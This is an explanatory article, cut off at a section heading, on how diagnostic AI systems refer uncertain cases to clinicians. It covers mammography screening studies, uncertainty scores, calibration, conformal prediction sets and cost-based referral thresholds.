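# Referring uncertain AI diagnoses to clinicians: thresholds, diagnostic error, workload and trust

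## What does it mean for a diagnostic system to refer a case?

Diagnostic AI systems use an image or a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease. Most return an answer for every patient. Some also compute an uncertainty score for each case, meant to show how likely the system's answer is to be wrong, and hand the case to a clinician when the score is too high. This handover is called referral, though research papers also call it deferral, abstention or rejection. The general method is called selective prediction. Many of the examples come from breast cancer screening, because screening programmes produce very large numbers of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), nearly all of them normal, and many programmes have two radiologists read each one.

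A 63-year-old woman in the Dutch screening programme had a mammogram that both radiologists rated as suspicious in the right breast. They recalled her for further tests, and she turned out to have an invasive cancer. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center later ran an AI model on more than 40,000 past examinations, including hers. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the model gave her a malignancy score of 44, too low for a recall. A programme that relied on the model alone would therefore have missed her cancer. But her uncertainty score was 0.98, high enough that the rule Verboom's team was testing would refer her examination to two radiologists for the usual double reading.

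Referral can catch a model's error only if the case has a high uncertainty score. The same release describes a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Her malignancy score was 30 and her uncertainty score was 0.57, low enough for the result to count as certain, so under the rule no radiologist would have seen her images. In reality, one radiologist judged them normal and the other suspicious, and she was recalled after arbitration. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed under the rule.

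### Three arrangements

Much depends on what happens to the cases that the system does not refer, and papers that share a vocabulary describe quite different clinics.

In the Dutch study, the system decides the confident cases alone and clinicians read the rest. Only this arrangement, called automation with referral, removes whole cases from clinicians' workload. In the study, 38% of examinations would have needed no radiologist, so nobody would have checked the system's decisions on them. If the system recalls a healthy woman, follow-up tests will show the mistake, though the recall causes some anxiety and extra procedures. A cancer it misses stays hidden until the woman has symptoms or comes to her next screening.

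Automation with referral now has regulatory approval in breast screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European CE certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, which it describes as a first for breast imaging. The device is class IIb, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. All other examinations still go to at least one radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, so even a mammogram that the software scores as almost certainly cancer gets a human reader. The Dutch rule would have automated some of these decisions too, leaving 19% of recalls to the AI, though Verboom thought it might be more acceptable for radiologists to review those as well. Vara itself does not expect programmes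 to adopt autonomous reading immediately.

In a second arrangement, a clinician makes every decision and the system gives no advice when it is uncertain. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in routine care at 12 German screening sites. The software put a "normal" tag on examinations that it scored as clearly unsuspicious. If it scored an examination as highly suspicious, it showed nothing unless a radiologist marked the examination as normal, and then it raised an alert and pointed to the suspicious region. It gave no advice on examinations in between. Radiologists could choose whether to use the software for each examination, but they read every examination either way.

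Withholding advice therefore saves minutes at most. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. Some of that gap would exist without tags, because normal images are quicker to read, and the study could not time the radiologists who worked without AI. But radiologists and the software can catch each other's errors. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, and alerts led them to 204 cancers they had first passed over. The software missed at least those 20 cancers, and any that the radiologists also missed would show up only in later follow-up.

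Some systems display a message when they withhold advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The screen could show predictions for pneumonia and heart failure, and the message "the model defers to you" in place of a prediction for chronic lung disease. The experiment tested an assumption in most simulations of referral, that a clinician who receives this message decides exactly as a clinician with no AI would.

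The third possibility is flagged advice, in which the clinician decides every case and sees every prediction, with the doubtful ones marked. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) suggests something like this when it says that a model that abstains could still display its output. The clinician's workload does not shrink, and may grow slightly because there are flags to consider. The clinician can in principle catch any error, but seeing a doubtful prediction can also bias them towards accepting it. Designers who withhold advice do so to prevent this effect, known as automation bias.

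The term "decision referral" has been used for more than one of these arrangements. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed it for a system that decides confident mammograms and refers the others. They tested the system on past examinations by assuming a radiologist who accepts every confident output. This assumption, which they noted is the same as full automation, meant they did not have to guess how people respond to advice. PRAIM then used the term for software whose confident outputs radiologists could overrule. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), and about 5% of the examinations tagged normal in the AI group still went to a consensus conference. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had closed all normal-tagged examinations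 automatically, as in the first arrangement, and found that the 20 cancers would have been missed.

### Measuring a system that refers

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test or reader identifies as sick, so each miss lowers it. Specificity is the share of healthy patients identified as healthy, so each false alarm lowers it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* studied 115,973 mammograms from the British National Health Service. Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%.

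Those sensitivities are far lower than the 84.6% that Leibig and colleagues measured for their AI working alone on data from new sites. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a cancer. The British researchers followed women for 39 months and included cancers that surfaced between screenings, while the German dataset held only cancers that screening had found.

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. In screening it is very low, at 6.2 women per 1,000 in PRAIM. It also depends on which cancers are counted. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of screening studies, reports a prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71% when only screen-detected cancers are counted, and 0.71% to 1.22% when cancers found later are included.

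In screening, an error rate has to be broken down into misses and false alarms, because the overall figure can mislead when the disease is rare. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer. It finds 540 cancers, misses 60, and raises 4,970 false alarms, so about one in ten of the women it flags has cancer. Its overall error rate is about 5%. A program that declared everyone healthy would have an error rate of only 0.6%, but it would miss all 600 cancers.

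These yes-or-no answers usually come from a predicted probability, or a score that serves as one. Patients are recalled if it is above a threshold and sent home if it is below. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. A system that refers cases needs at least one more threshold. Leibig and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system called examinations scoring below the lower one normal and those scoring above the higher one suspicious, and it sent the rest to the radiologist. Other systems, including the Dutch one, keep the recall threshold and apply the referral threshold to a separate uncertainty score.

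The share of cases that go to clinicians is the referral rate. Retained error is the system's error rate on the cases it keeps. Team error is the error rate over all cases, whoever decided them:

team error = (1 − referral rate) × retained error + referral rate × clinicians' error on referred cases

Suppose a system refers 40,000 of 100,000 cases to clinicians. It makes 300 errors on the 60,000 it keeps, and clinicians make 1,600 on the rest. Retained error, the error rate on the cases the system keeps, is 0.5%, and team error, the rate across all cases, is 1.9%. If a more cautious version refers 90,000 cases, it might make 10 errors on the 10,000 it keeps, while clinicians make 2,700. Retained error falls to 0.1%, but team error rises to 2.7% because clinicians now decide 50,000 more cases that the system diagnosed more accurately than they do.

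In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues add up the model's and the doctors' errors at every possible referral rate. Counting only errors on the cases the model keeps would make a system that always abstains look best. If the uncertainty score is no better than random, the combined error rate moves in a straight line from the model's to the doctors' as more cases are referred. A useful score bends this line downwards, and its lowest point can be below both the model's error rate and the doctors'. In their tests on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours, with assessments by 66 doctors, referring cases past that point raised the combined error rate.

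Retained error still matters when nobody checks the retained cases. *TRUST* (2026), a paper on automatic dismissal of mammograms, defines it as the cancer rate among dismissed women and uses an exact binomial procedure to quantify the statistical uncertainty in that rate.

### High risk and high uncertainty

Suppose a model gives a patient a 97% probability of cancer. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 patients given that probability have cancer, so her risk is high and the model's uncertainty is low. At 3%, both risk and uncertainty are low. At 50%, uncertainty is at its maximum for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

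Screening programmes recall women whose probability of cancer is far below 50%. In PRAIM, only 14.9% of the women recalled had cancer. If confidence is measured by distance from 50%, a predicted probability of 10% counts as a fairly confident "healthy". Yet a woman with that probability is about sixteen times as likely to have cancer as the average woman screened, and not much less likely to have it than the average woman recalled. A rule that referred only cases near 50% would leave her diagnosis to the AI.

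In the Dutch data, the model's uncertainty was only loosely connected to the risk of cancer. Cancer was about as common among the examinations that the model scored as uncertain (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000), with overlapping margins of error. The model was worse at separating women with cancer from those without it in the uncertain group, which also contained more younger women with dense breasts. So a woman referred because the model is uncertain has no particular reason for alarm. Triage by risk is a different policy. In the randomised MASAI trial, which Eisemann and colleagues describe as risk-based, the AI sorted examinations into those for one reader and those for two.

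There is also more than one kind of uncertainty. Kompa and colleagues distinguish a probability near 50% from one that is unstable. To illustrate the second kind, they drew 1,000 random resamples of a heart disease dataset, trained a simple model on each, and measured how much the estimates for two patients varied. One patient had an estimated risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the other had an estimated risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The first patient is the more uncertain case if uncertainty is measured by closeness to 50%, but the second is if it is measured by instability, and Kompa and colleagues would flag the second for more information before a decision. Systems can therefore refer different patients depending on which of these two reasonable scores they use.

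### From character recognition to medicine

The idea is older than medical AI. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) studied how machines that read printed characters could make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived an optimum rejection rule, which weighs the penalty for an error against the penalty for a rejection, and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work and sorts the grounds for rejection into ambiguity, where a model cannot tell the classes apart, and novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. The modern names, selective prediction and selective classification, came with work by El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and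 El-Yaniv (2017). *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites this work as the source of the trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors. Learning to defer, which trains the referral rule on the errors of both model and clinician, came later.

Medicine was slow to adopt models that can abstain. Kompa and colleagues examined four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016, for eye disease, skin cancer, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and found that none could abstain. They argued that a medical model should be able to answer "I don't know", much as a doctor asks a colleague for a second opinion, and that a high uncertainty score could prompt further laboratory tests as well as a second look. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* separates these responses into two actions, asking for more information about the patient and transferring the case to a clinician.

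Kompa's article also predicted that doctors would trust such models because they would know when to accept an output, but it offered no experiment with doctors to support this. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reviewed the existing algorithms and found none that modelled how a deferral, or the way a system announces it, affects the accuracy of the person who receives the case.

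## How does a system estimate that it may be wrong?

A system can't check its answer against the true diagnosis when a patient arrives, so its uncertainty score has to rely on measurable signs that tend to accompany errors, such as a probability close to 50% or disagreement between several models. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) propose that a system should be right when it is certain and uncertain when it is wrong. It may also be uncertain about cases it gets right, though a clinician has to spend some time on each of those.

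### Scores from a single probability

A neural network for diagnosis produces one raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. The simplest uncertainty score is 1 minus the highest probability. A patient with a 95% probability of disease gets a score of 0.05, and a patient at 50% gets 0.5.

This score measures closeness to 50%. If a clinic acts at a different threshold, designers can measure the distance from that threshold instead. For example, with a recall threshold of 3%, a woman at 4% is a close call, but a woman at 50% is not.

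Entropy is the other common score. For two possible answers, with p as the probability of disease, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Binary entropy equals 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95, and zero when the model is completely sure. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.20 for those two probabilities but leave the order of patients unchanged.

With only two possible diagnoses, entropy and the simplest score rank patients in the same order, so the same people are referred at any given referral rate. With more diagnoses, the rankings can differ. For example, a model might give one skin lesion a 50% probability of being melanoma and 50% of being a harmless mole, and give another lesion 60% for one diagnosis and 10% for each of four others. The first lesion is more uncertain by the simplest score (0.5 against 0.4), but the second is more uncertain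 by entropy (1.77 bits against 1) because the doubt is spread over more diagnoses.

### Ambiguous images and thin training data

A model's diagnosis can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, for instance when the photograph is blurred or the disease is at an early stage. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A diagnosis can also be unreliable because the model's training data contained few similar patients, which is called epistemic uncertainty. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) explains that more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

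A single probability mainly reflects ambiguity. A network can assign 95% probability to its diagnosis of an image unlike anything in its training data, and the probability does not indicate that the image is unfamiliar. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites papers going back to 2016 that make this point.

Developers usually detect thin training data by looking for disagreement among several predictions for the same case. In a deep ensemble, they train several networks that start from different random settings. The networks should agree on cases that the training data cover well, but may give different answers where the data are sparse. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to keep it from memorising the examples, and developers normally disable it afterwards.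 If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 50 times, they get 50 slightly different probabilities. The average is the prediction and the spread is the uncertainty score. Test-time augmentation instead keeps the network fixed and varies the image, for example by rotating or flipping it.

Mutual information is meant to isolate the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the networks. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The table shows it for three invented patients, each assessed by four networks.

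| Probabilities of disease from the four networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the four entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The entropy of the average prediction does not distinguish between the first two patients. Mutual information flags only the second, for whom each network is confident but the networks disagree. A rule based on mutual information alone would therefore not refer the first patient to a clinician, even though that diagnosis is as likely to be wrong as right.

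In practice, it is much harder to separate uncertainty caused by thin training data from uncertainty caused by ambiguity. MacRae and colleagues retrained models on steadily larger groups of patients, though these models predicted side effects and survival after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, not diagnoses. A score that measures thin training data should fall as the data grow. Variance and mutual information, which should have fallen, did so in only one of the four models, and only with the ensemble. Entropy stayed level or rose slightly, as expected of a score that mostly reflects ambiguity. The largest training sets had fewer than 1,000 patients, which may have been too few for the differences between the networks' predictions to shrink. Mutual information was also erratic, because it is a small difference between two entropies and random variation between runs can swamp it.

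Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, give another reason for doubt. They trained networks of the same basic design on the same skin images, using several uncertainty methods. When the task was to separate malignant from other lesions, the share of entropy attributed to the model was 39% with Monte Carlo dropout, 16% with the deep ensemble, and about 3% with a variant of dropout that switches off connections. These figures should be much closer together if this split of the entropy described the patients.

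Referral may not require separating uncertainty by cause. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows mathematically that selective prediction works best when cases are ranked by total uncertainty, since an error counts the same whatever caused it. The cause matters more when deciding what to do next. Retaking a blurred photograph may resolve the uncertainty in one case, while another requires more training data.

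### An early test on retinal photographs

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration that such scores can guide referral. The team trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and tested them on 53,576 photographs. The uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the predicted probability of disease across dropout runs. For one diseased eye, every run gave 100%, so the score was zero. For another eye, the runs averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and the network wrongly classified it as diseased.

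When they set aside the 20% of photographs with the highest scores, the network was right on at least 90% of the rest. As a control, they also set aside a random 20%, which left accuracy at about 87%, the same as with no referral. So the improvement came from the score and not merely from handling fewer cases. The improvement was modest, with error on the retained photographs falling from about 13% to about 10%. Those photographs still contained roughly three in five of the network's errors. No doctor read the referred photographs, so the experiment could not measure team error.

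The referred photographs tended to be the ambiguous ones. At one threshold, nearly 20% of them came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8% of those not referred.

Leibig and colleagues also tried using the entropy of the network's ordinary output, with dropout switched off. For mild disease, this did worse than random referral until about 30% of cases had been referred, judged by how well the network separated healthy from diseased eyes among the remaining cases. Entropy computed from the average of the dropout runs worked about as well as the standard deviation. This suggests that much of the benefit came from averaging many predictions, and less from measuring their spread.

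### Unfamiliar images

A network with two possible answers will give one of them even for a picture of a dog. Leibig and colleagues ran 49,101 everyday photographs through their retinal networks to test whether the dropout score would identify such images. The score was higher on average than for real retinal photographs, but the two groups were hard to tell apart, especially for mild disease. The dropout runs vary the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased", so an image far from all the training images can still get a low score if it stays on the same side of every version of that boundary.

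A dedicated detector estimates how closely an image resembles the training data, regardless of the diagnosis. Leibig and colleagues' network summarised each photograph as 512 numbers. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress these to 32 numbers and then rebuild the original 512. It rebuilt them accurately for retinal photographs but poorly for everyday ones, so a large reconstruction error marked an unfamiliar image. Other detectors measure how far an image's summary is from a typical example of each class.

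This kind of detector can't identify familiar-looking images that are hard to diagnose, so a system may need both the detector and an ordinary uncertainty score. *probly* (2026), a software library with a benchmark on general images, tests selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks.

Differences in how hospitals photograph lesions can affect a network's uncertainty. In the skin study by Koole and colleagues, one hospital photographed lesions on a white background while the others used black. Its images had the highest average entropy and the lowest accuracy. When the researchers replaced the white with black on 16 images, entropy fell, although the lesions were the same. Another visual detail seemed to make the networks too certain. Nearly all the non-malignant images with very low entropy showed a measurement marker that a clinician had placed next to the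 lesion. The networks seemed to treat the marker as a sign of a harmless lesion, although it means that somebody thought the lesion worth measuring.

### Calibration

Suppose a system gives 200 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 160 are correct. If it were well calibrated, about 180 would be correct. Its accuracy is 80%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points in this group.

Researchers usually summarize calibration with expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. If the system above also gave 800 diagnoses at 99% confidence and 776 of those (97%) were correct, its expected calibration error would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percentage points. The average can hide poor calibration for a particular condition.

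In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Their calibration errors were typically 4% to 10%. The researchers attributed this partly to training, in which a network that already classifies nearly all its examples correctly can still improve its score by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%.

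Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards an even split. In the example, a temperature of about 1.59 would turn 90% into 80%, 99% into 95%, and 60% into 56%. A single number can't fit every group perfectly, and this one would overcorrect the diagnoses at 99%. Developers choose the temperature that makes the true diagnoses most probable overall in labelled cases they kept out of training. For one network on a standard set of everyday images, Guo and colleagues cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. The network's answers stayed the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

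Temperature scaling can make a model overconfident if it is fitted on too few labelled cases. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that if the model gets all of those cases right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes the model fully confident in every prediction. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

### Ranking errors is a different skill

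To refer the 20% most uncertain cases, a system only needs to rank likely errors at the top. Temperature scaling changes the confidence scores but, for a yes-or-no diagnosis, never the order of the cases, so the system refers the same patients with or without it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue more generally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that calibration methods of this type do little for selective prediction because they rarely change the ranking. Improving the ranking requires new information, such as predictions from several models or richer image features.

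A model can be well calibrated and still fail to rank cases by how likely it is to be wrong. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions can't help choose whom to refer. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports a similar problem on 25,596 chest X-rays. After temperature scaling, confidence had a calibration error of 0.0015 but scored 0.40 for ranking failures, below the 0.5 expected from random ordering.

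In the 2017 retinal study, Leibig and colleagues said ordinary entropy failed because the network's probabilities were miscalibrated. But temperature scaling could not have fixed this, because it would have left the patients in the same order of uncertainty.

A threshold that weighs the consequences of an error against those of a referral needs calibrated confidence scores. Suppose a clinic refers cases whenever the chance of an error is above 15%. The overconfident system described earlier would not refer its 200 cases at 90% confidence, because their stated chance of error is 10%. Their true chance of error is 20%, so all of them should have been referred under the clinic's rule. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) calls calibrated confidence a core requirement for selective prediction. This is true of rules like the clinic's, but not of rules that refer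 a fixed share of cases.

Some systems use both kinds of rule. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, first sent a radiologist the images on which five networks disagreed most. They set this threshold so that a chosen share of images would pass. For each image that passed, the system suggested no biopsy if the probability of cancer was low, recommended biopsy if it was high, and sent the image to the radiologist if it was in between. These later cut-offs apply to the probabilities themselves, so the researchers calibrated each network beforehand. Calibration error was 0.014 on images from the same dataset and 0.19 on images from another.

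### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses, instead of a single one, that contains the true diagnosis at a guaranteed rate. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* points out that dropout scores have no such guarantee.

For example, developers might keep 999 patients with known diagnoses out of training and aim for sets of answers that include the true diagnosis for 90% of new patients. For each of the 999, the procedure computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a high value means the model did badly. It then takes the 900th smallest value. If this is 0.70, the set for a new patient includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A patient with an 85% probability of disease gets a set containing only "disease".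 A patient with a 55% probability gets both "disease" and "no disease", so the system refers the case.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The main one is that new patients come from the same population as the 999. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces more sets with both answers and so more referrals.

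If the model is already right on more than 90% of the 999 patients, a 90% target never produces a set with both answers, because the cut-off rises above 50%. Doubtful patients get an empty set instead, so the system has to refer them too, or the designer has to choose a stricter target. The 90% target also applies to all patients, not just those the system keeps. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients get both answers. Those sets always contain the correct answer, so the system can reach 90% overall by being right on only 500 of the 600 patients it keeps, an error rate of 17%.

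The standard guarantee is also an average over patients, so it may not hold in each subgroup. If sets contain the true diagnosis for 93% of 900 light-skinned patients and 63% of 100 dark-skinned patients, the overall rate is still 90%. Likewise, cancer is so rare in screening that the sets could reach 90% overall while omitting the true diagnosis for every woman who has it.

Developers can run the procedure separately for each group only if they have enough labelled patients in each one. The skin test set used by Koole and colleagues had three to six malignant images for each of two darker skin types and almost none for the darkest. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

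### Does any score win consistently?

Recent comparisons have found no score that is best everywhere. The largest, *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), tested three models on each of three diseases, using more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets. With error on the retained photographs held to 5%, one of the models could keep 61% of photographs for glaucoma using test-time augmentation, against 44% using the simplest score. For age-related macular degeneration, the figures were 57% and 5%. Test-time augmentation averages over altered copies of an image, which also changes the predictions themselves, so some of this gain may not come from better ranking.

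The order reversed for diabetic retinopathy. Averaged over all referral rates, the same model's retained error was 18.4% with test-time augmentation and 16.7% with the simplest score. No method could keep more than 6% of photographs at a retained error of 5% with any of the three models.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions ranked errors worse than the simplest score in all nine combinations of disease and model. However, Jebeli and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network to save computing, so the ensemble members shared all the other layers and were less able to disagree than separate networks would be. The thyroid study is a better test of disagreement because it trained five networks more fully. There too, the simplest score and the variance of the predictions both ranked errors better than mutual information, although none of the three was best on every measure of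 triage. Conformal sets were more consistent in the retinal comparison. With a 90% target, they contained the true answer for about 86% to 95% of photographs, but Jebeli and colleagues did not check subgroups or how often the sets contained both answers.

*SpatialUQ* compared 16 methods on chest X-rays and also found that none was best on every criterion. In *probly*'s benchmark, evidential methods, which train a network to output its own uncertainty directly, were consistently worse than the baseline. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review, however, favours deep ensembles with calibration added afterwards, and identifies no method that consistently does better. It also notes that ordinary class probabilities are often quite good uncertainty estimates, and recommends that every study compare its more compute-intensive method with them.

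The choice of method may matter less than might be expected from the number available. Koole and colleagues found that their five methods ranked skin images by uncertainty in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91 for malignancy (1 would mean identical order). The methods differed more in calibration, where the deep ensemble was clearly best. Its error rate was 7.4% on all images, and 2.5% on those that remained after the 20% it was most uncertain about were referred. This means the referred images included almost three quarters of its errors, although it had classified about three in four of the referred images correctly.

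Since the methods agree so much, they are also overconfident about some of the same images. For each method, Koole and colleagues counted how many of the other four got an image wrong. Entropy rose with that count at first, as it should, but on images that all four others got wrong, it fell again and overconfidence was highest. The networks had the same basic design and training images, so we should expect some shared mistakes, and a more varied set of models might do better. With networks like these, a rule that refers only high-entropy images will miss some of the errors that nearly every model makes.

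## Where should the referral threshold be set?

The oldest method assigns a loss to each outcome and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss for each patient. Chow derived this rule in 1970. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it needs only three numbers: the loss from a miss (M), a false alarm (F) and a referral (R). These can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one.

Suppose a patient has a probability p of disease. Clearing her automatically is a mistake only if she is sick, so its expected cost is pM. Calling her positive is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Referring her costs R either way. Referral is cheaper than clearing her when p is above R/M, and cheaper than a positive call when p is below 1 − R/F. The system should therefore:

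- clear her automatically if p is below R/M
- call her positive automatically if p is above 1 − R/F
- refer her if p lies between the two.

With M = 100, F = 5 and R = 1, the limits are 1% and 80%. The table gives the expected costs for four patients.

| Probability of disease | Clear | Call positive | Refer | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Clear |
| 3% | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | Refer |
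| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Call positive |

If R rises to 2, the system refers only patients whose probability of disease is between 2% and 60%. This range narrows from both ends as R increases, and it closes when R reaches about 4.8. Above that, referral is never the best option, and a single recall threshold of 4.8% is enough.

The referral band is lopsided because a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Clearing a patient and calling her positive have the same expected cost when her probability of disease is 4.8%, and the band extends around that point. Each extra percentage point of risk adds 1 unit to the expected cost of clearing her but takes only 0.05 units off the expected cost of calling her positive. With R = 1, the band therefore extends less than 4 points below 4.8% and 75 points above it. If the two errors cost the same, the band would be symmetrical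 around 50%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a referral costs a fifth as much as either error, so cases between 20% and 80% are referred.

In screening, very few women have a probability of cancer above 60%, so the lower limit determines almost all of the workload. The upper limit depends more on policy. Vara's software leaves every recall to a radiologist, which amounts to treating a false alarm that nobody has reviewed as very harmful and pushes the upper limit towards 100%.

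Both limits are probabilities, so their reliability depends on the model's calibration. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. It describes an alternative in which developers use the rates of hits and false alarms at each possible threshold to choose the two thresholds with the lowest total cost. Developers still need to know the costs, and the model must rank patients well, but its probabilities don't have to be right.

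### What a referral costs

Counting only the clinician's time sets R too low. Clinicians also make mistakes on referred cases, and R should include the expected loss from those mistakes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states Chow's rule with the expert's mistakes included, so that a case is referred only if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert.

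The correction can be large. Suppose that reading a case costs 0.5 in clinicians' time, and that clinicians miss 20% of sick patients and raise false alarms for 5% of healthy ones. If R covers only the time, the system refers patients between 0.5% and 90%. With the errors included, R becomes

0.5 + 0.20 × 100 × p + 0.05 × 5 × (1 − p)

which rises from 0.75 for a patient who is certainly healthy to 20.5 for one who is certainly sick. The system should now refer only patients between about 0.9% and 17%. The upper limit falls so far because an automatic positive call can't miss a disease, whereas a clinician who reads the same case might. This assumes that clinicians miss the same share of sick patients at every probability. They probably miss fewer when the signs are obvious, and this would raise the upper limit again.

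A clinician's reading can be treated as another imperfect diagnostic test, and doctors have long had a rule for deciding when a test is worth doing. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who recommended testing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat even after a negative result. The limits of 0.9% and 17% come from the same formulas, with the cost of the clinician's time added.

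The review by de Rooij and colleagues also gives thresholds for tuberculosis in patients with HIV, based on how doctors in South Africa responded to written cases. Testing was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97% for stable inpatients, and between 0.08% and 23% for unstable inpatients. Both thresholds are lower for unstable patients because a missed diagnosis would do them more harm. Using the same pair of thresholds for all patients may therefore not work very well for either group.

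The hard part is getting anyone to say how bad each outcome is. The same review compares the probability above which health workers said they would treat tuberculosis with a threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment. The health workers' average was 52.5% among 28 in Rwanda and 25% among 242 in South Asia, while the calculated thresholds were mostly about 2% to 6%. A threshold of 25% implies that leaving a sick patient untreated is 3 times as bad as treating a healthy one, and a threshold of 2.5% implies that it is 39 times as bad. If F is 5 and R is 1, the lower limit for referral would be 6.7% under the first ratio and 0.5% under the second.

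De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to harm from a treatment they ordered than to harm from a disease they left untreated. Including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9% in the Rwandan study but changed it little in the South Asian study (from 2.9% to 2.0%). The gap might also reflect pressure on scarce resources. Either way, a designer who asks clinicians for M and F could get numbers that differ by a factor of ten from those in the medical literature.

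### Fixing the workload or the error rate

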